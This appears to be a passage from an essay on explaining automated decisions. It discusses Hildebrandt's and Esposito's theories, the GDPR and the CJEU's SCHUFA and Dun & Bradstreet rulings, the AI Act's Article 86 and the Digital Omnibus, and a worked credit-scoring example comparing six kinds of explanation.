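Psychologists and statisticians might reply that they have been asking Hildebrandt's question for decades. In their terms, a measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. They test this by checking whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept and differs from measures of concepts easily confused with it. Cost would fail both tests as a measure of need, since patients with equal costs were not equally sick, and cost partly tracked access to care. The bias evaluation checklist includes the question of whether a hospital model's prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes.

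The objection is right for cases like this one, because measurement theory offers definite tests and Hildebrandt mostly offers a reason to carry them out. Her approach adds more where people disagree about the concept itself. Doctors can largely agree on what would show that one patient is sicker than another, but there is no such agreement about fairness, so a bank has to choose a definition before it can validate a measure of it. Statistical tests can show what follows from each definition, but who gets to choose the definition is partly a question of power, and Hildebrandt wants that question discussed openly.

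### Esposito on explanation as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito also thinks that a model's inner workings are the wrong thing to explain, but draws a different conclusion. In *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), she points out that people explain their decisions without revealing what their neurons did. They give clues that help the listener make sense of the decision, and adapt them to what the listener wants to know. She adopts the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's description of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that they make it easier to continue the conversation. A machine could explain its decisions in the same way while remaining entirely opaque.

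This fits Watson's point that a patient and his doctor need different explanations, but it has a danger that Hildebrandt's approach mostly avoids. If what the user understands does not have to relate to the machine's processes, as Esposito holds, a reformulation can satisfy the listener and still be false, like the reasons that language models gave for leaving Einstein off a list. It can also repeat a mistake in the design. A patient who asked the health-care algorithm why she was not selected might be told that her expected need was low because she had seldom been in hospital. She would easily understand this answer, but it would hide the key fact that the score measured cost. Esposito does want users to exercise some control through the conversation. To do that, this patient would need to know what the algorithm was designed to predict, which is the kind of information Hildebrandt wants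 designers to provide.

In law, Esposito fears that algorithms will have to explain too much. Legal argument relies on ambiguity, and a very precise explanation may leave less room to interpret or contest a decision. A duty to take "reasonable" care, for example, lets each side argue about what was reasonable, whereas a numerical threshold settles the matter in advance. Hildebrandt would probably agree about the threshold, but she would say that someone had to choose the number, and that people can still dispute that choice if they know about it.

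### From proxies to claims about products

In her keynote *A New Hermeneutics for Computational Law*, Hildebrandt (2023) described the same idea as the difference between "counting as" and "counting of". She maintains that what matters is not computable, but that people can always make it computable, and can do so in different ways with different consequences. The first claim is hard to test as stated. The third is the useful one, and the choice between cost and illness as a target illustrates it well.

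She also turned the idea into questions that a buyer could ask a supplier. What problem does the system solve, which problems does it leave unsolved, and what new ones does it create? What do its makers claim it can do, and how could they substantiate the claim? Her research project built an online tool around the last two questions, the Typology of Legal Technologies, which compares legal software makers' published claims with the evidence for them. COHUBICOL's *Innovation of Legal Method* reports that a master's course in Tel Aviv has used it to teach law and technology. Comparing claims with evidence is less ambitious than thick description and easier to repeat. For the health-care algorithm, it would have meant comparing a claim that the algorithm finds patients with complex needs with evidence that it predicts costs.

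The demand that people should help decide what their data mean has been less developed in practice. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (2025) proposes something similar for recommender systems on very large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. It would give citizens a right to influence what these systems optimise for. Millions of users share each system and want different things from it. Any procedure for combining their wishes, whether a vote, survey or panel, would itself need a measurable proxy for what people want.

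## The legal right to an explanation of an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, lets borrowers ask how a bank's software reached a decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much the bank has to disclose, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered much of the question in February 2025.

### Four articles and a recital

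Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a member of staff intervene.

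Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give people information when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people request it themselves. All three entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and to know its significance and likely consequences for them.

None of these articles mentions an explanation. Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, lists several safeguards for people facing automated decisions, including a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create rights on their own.

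In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained. The legislators put explanation in the recital but left it out of the safeguards in Article 22. Organisations also have to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. The same words in Article 15 should mean the same thing. On this reading, a bank could send every applicant the same text saying that it estimates risk from income, debt and recent addresses.

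Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision. Someone who knows only that debt matters in general cannot tell whether it affected the decision in her case. The sceptics' opponents had the better argument about the text's purpose, though not about how legislators drafted it.

### When a score is already a decision

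*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about this, it told her the score and broadly outlined its methods. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

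If SCHUFA had been right about that, OQ might not have received an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

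It is still uncertain how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The ruling clearly applies if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it may not apply if the bank's staff look at other evidence and refuse 60 of the 100.

The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The only candidate was a German law on credit scoring, and the judges left the German court to decide whether that law met the GDPR's conditions. The law requires a recognised statistical method to show that the data behind a score are relevant to the probability being estimated. It also forbids scores based only on one particular proxy, a person's address data. But "relevant" here means useful for prediction, so a lender could still count three addresses in two years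 against someone without showing that moving house causes defaults.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what an explanation must contain, a question left open by the SCHUFA ruling, which had established who owes one. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The agency had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but the score suggested very good credit and so did not explain the refusal.

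CK then had to get the 2019 ruling enforced. The Viennese court handling the enforcement asked an expert what the agency should disclose. He listed the data the agency had processed about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different entries receive the same value. So that she could check all this, he added a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

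The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result of an automated decision. Like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned from the information's purpose. People cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand how it was made. The court also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness, the Romanian one relevance and the Spanish one importance, while the English and German words can also mean intelligible. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and understandable.

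The organisation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation is not excused from explaining a system because it is too complicated. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

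A language model's plausible reason for a refusal would not meet the "actually applied" standard if that reason had played no part in the decision. Neither would the version of Shapley values that can give credit to an input the model never uses.

This standard is hard to enforce, however. The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score and compare it with other people's. A short statement about what would have changed the result is far easier to understand, but she would have to trust the company that wrote it. Dun & Bradstreet had already given her information that did not match the refusal. The CJEU required the company to explain that mismatch, but did not give her a general right to everything she would need to check the explanation herself.

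### How courts weigh trade secrets

Regulators and courts are mainly responsible for checking. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. For example, a judge might examine a bank's full formula and order the bank to tell the applicant which changes would have led to a loan, without requiring it to disclose the exact weights.

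The company therefore cannot settle the matter just by calling something a secret, and national legislators cannot settle it in advance. Austria had a rule that normally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this rule incompatible with the GDPR because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. Under Recital 63, protecting secrets should also not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

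This protection depends on someone being willing to pursue a case, and few people would spend years doing so over a phone contract. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the ruling from Luxembourg, which only settled how the Viennese court should interpret the law.

### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The GDPR leaves out many decisions that a person makes with the help of software. Suppose a loan officer sees the bank's 30 per cent score, reads the applicant's payslips, talks to her and then refuses the loan. Article 22 probably does not apply, because the computer did not make the decision alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for such cases. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, people can ask the organisation that used a "high-risk" system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements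 of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include most assessments of people's creditworthiness.

The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that the article matters only when someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. It could be quite valuable for the loan officer's decision, because the "main elements of the decision" should include how the officer interpreted the payslips and the conversation, which no account of the software would reveal.

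It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted the AI part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify its technology laws. This postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for high-risk systems of the kind banks use. Parliament and the Council of national governments had both favoured that date in the negotiations, as described in Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules, so a borrower could argue that her right has existed since August 2026. The bank could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying them apply. Even if she won that argument, the bank might have little to tell her, because suppliers'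 duties to document their systems were also postponed. In practice, she may have to wait until the end of 2027.

### Proposals to change Article 22

The other part of the Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and several governments also wanted to keep the prohibition. By April 2026 the Council's working paper *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) had restored the existing structure and added a recital clarifying that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

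That clarification would matter to banks, because a loan applicant can now argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary", since loan officers assessed applications for generations without software. That argument would usually fail under the new recital, but the applicant would keep her rights to an explanation and to human review.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), talks can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, so the existing Article 22 was still in force in late November 2026. The Council also wants to let organisations treat a request for information as excessive if they can prove "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests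 solely to cause harm. An applicant who writes twice because she did not understand the first answer should not have her request treated as excessive under this rule.

### Counterfactual explanations and their causal weakness

The CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data closely resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017. Such an explanation describes what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out how to get a better one, without anyone having to examine the model's internal workings. Although Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR required explanations of individual decisions, they thought organisations should provide this kind.

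Take the woman who was refused 10,000 euros, and suppose that for applicants like her the bank's software calculates the risk of default, in per cent, as

risk = 4 + 2D + 4A − I/2

where D is existing debt in thousands of euros, A is the number of addresses in the past two years and I is monthly income in hundreds of euros. She owes 12,000 euros, has had three addresses and earns 2,000 euros a month, so her risk is

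4 + 24 + 12 − 10 = 30

and the bank lends only to people at 20 or below.

Many changes would bring her down to 20. To choose one, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered applicant x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − 20)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first part penalises missing the target score, with λ large enough to bring the result close to it. The second, d, measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. They add up the changes in each input after dividing each by how much that input typically varies. Suppose the typical variation is 4,000 euros for debt, one address, and 500 euros for income.

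| Change | New risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of 7,000 euros instead of 12,000 | 20 | 1.25 |
| One address instead of three, and debt of 11,000 euros | 20 | 2.25 |
| Income of 4,000 euros instead of 2,000 | 20 | 4 |

The bank would tell her about the debt. But if debt typically varied by only 1,000 euros, the distances would be 5, 3 and 4, and the bank would tell her about her addresses as well. All three statements are true of the model. Which one she hears depends on the measure of distance, and a bank could choose the measure that gives the answer it prefers.

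A more serious weakness is that a counterfactual describes what would change the model's decision, and following it may not change the outcome the model is meant to predict. The applicant could borrow 5,000 euros from her sister, pay off part of her recorded debt and apply again. If the bank's files do not show family loans, her score falls to 20 and she gets the money. Her chance of keeping up the payments has hardly changed, because she still owes as much as before.

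The calculation also assumes that every other input stays the same. Suppose she finds a job that pays 800 euros a month more, but has to move to another town to take it. The extra income lowers her score by 4 points and the fourth address raises it by 4, so her score is still 30 even though she can now afford the loan much more easily.

Researchers call a person's ability to get a different decision through her own actions "recourse". A counterfactual gives her recourse only if she can make the change without altering the other inputs, and if the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. To improve her actual prospects, she needs to know what causes people like her to default, which the formula cannot show. This weakness matters less for the CJEU's purpose, because to contest a past decision she mainly needs to know how the model treated her data.

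### Six answers to one refusal

The bank could give this applicant at least six kinds of answer, depending on what it counts as an explanation. The figures are again invented.

| Kind of answer | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rate | Of 150 borrowers in our test with scores near 30 per cent, 46 defaulted. |
| Feature attribution | The average score is 12. Your debt added 10 points, your addresses 6 and your income 2. |
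| Counterfactual explanation | With debts of 7,000 euros instead of 12,000, you would have received the loan. |
| Causal advice | In a trial, people like you defaulted less often when they repaid 100 euros a month for longer, instead of 150. |
| Account of the proxies | We count three missed payments in a year as a default. Four in ten of these borrowers later repaid in full. |
| Legal justification | Our policy rules out loans that bring repayments above 40 per cent of income. Yours would reach 42.5 per cent. |

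She can use the accuracy rate to ask whether the model is equally reliable for people who move often, but not to find a mistake in her own file. The rate would not count as an explanation under the 2025 ruling, because she cannot learn from it which of her data the bank used. The law deals with accuracy separately. Recital 71 calls for appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors, and the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that a national law authorising automated decisions must require both.

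The attribution shows her which data the bank used, so she can check them. If she showed that two of her three addresses were the same flat, the bank would have to correct A to 2, which would lower her score to 26, and it would still refuse her. She could not have worked this out from the attribution, because its 6 points for addresses compare her with an average borrower, who has had 1.5, whereas each address adds 4 points to the score. A court might accept the attribution if the bank explained in plain words what the points mean, but the attribution does not show how a change in her data would have affected the result.

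The counterfactual does show this, and it is the closest of the six to the CJEU's own suggestion. If 5,000 euros of the recorded debt belong to her former husband, she knows that correcting the file would get her the loan. But this sentence might not be enough, because it leaves out the bank's use of her addresses and income. A safer letter would list all three inputs and how a change in each would have affected the result. With only one address, for instance, her score would have been 22 and the bank would still have refused her. Because this model is simple, the bank could also explain the whole formula in a few lines. Nothing in the ruling prevents this, since the judges objected to complex formulas that people cannot understand. Being easy to explain in full is one practical advantage of the readable models that Rudin recommends.

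The causal advice comes from an experiment. Suppose the bank lent to 400 applicants with scores near 30 per cent and assigned half of them at random to the lower instalments. Of those paying 150 euros a month, 60 (30 per cent) defaulted, compared with 36 (18 per cent) of those paying 100. With groups of this size, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percentage points. For someone who still needs the money, this is probably the most useful answer of the six. It gives her little basis for contesting the refusal, except to argue that the bank should have offered different terms. It would not satisfy the ruling, because it describes what affects repayment and not how the bank decided. Following the advice would not change her score either, because the formula does not include the instalments on the new loan.

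An account of the proxies lets her dispute the design, such as the choice to treat late payers as defaulters. This account alone would fail the 2025 test, because it does not connect her data with her result. It arguably belongs in a fuller answer, because the bank has to explain the principles it applied, and its definition of a default is one of them. The judges did not discuss how the agency defined the outcome it predicted, so a bank could argue that it need not reveal its own definition.

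The justification lets her contest the decision on legal grounds, by asking whether the 40 per cent rule is lawful and whether the bank applied it correctly. She can also propose instalments of 100 euros, which would bring her monthly repayments to 800 euros, exactly 40 per cent of her income. But the software never calculated this ratio. It refused her because her score was above 20, so the letter does not describe the procedure actually applied and would fail as an explanation under Article 15. The bank still needs a justification for other purposes. Unless an exception in Article 22 covers its automated refusals, it may not make them, however clearly it explains them.
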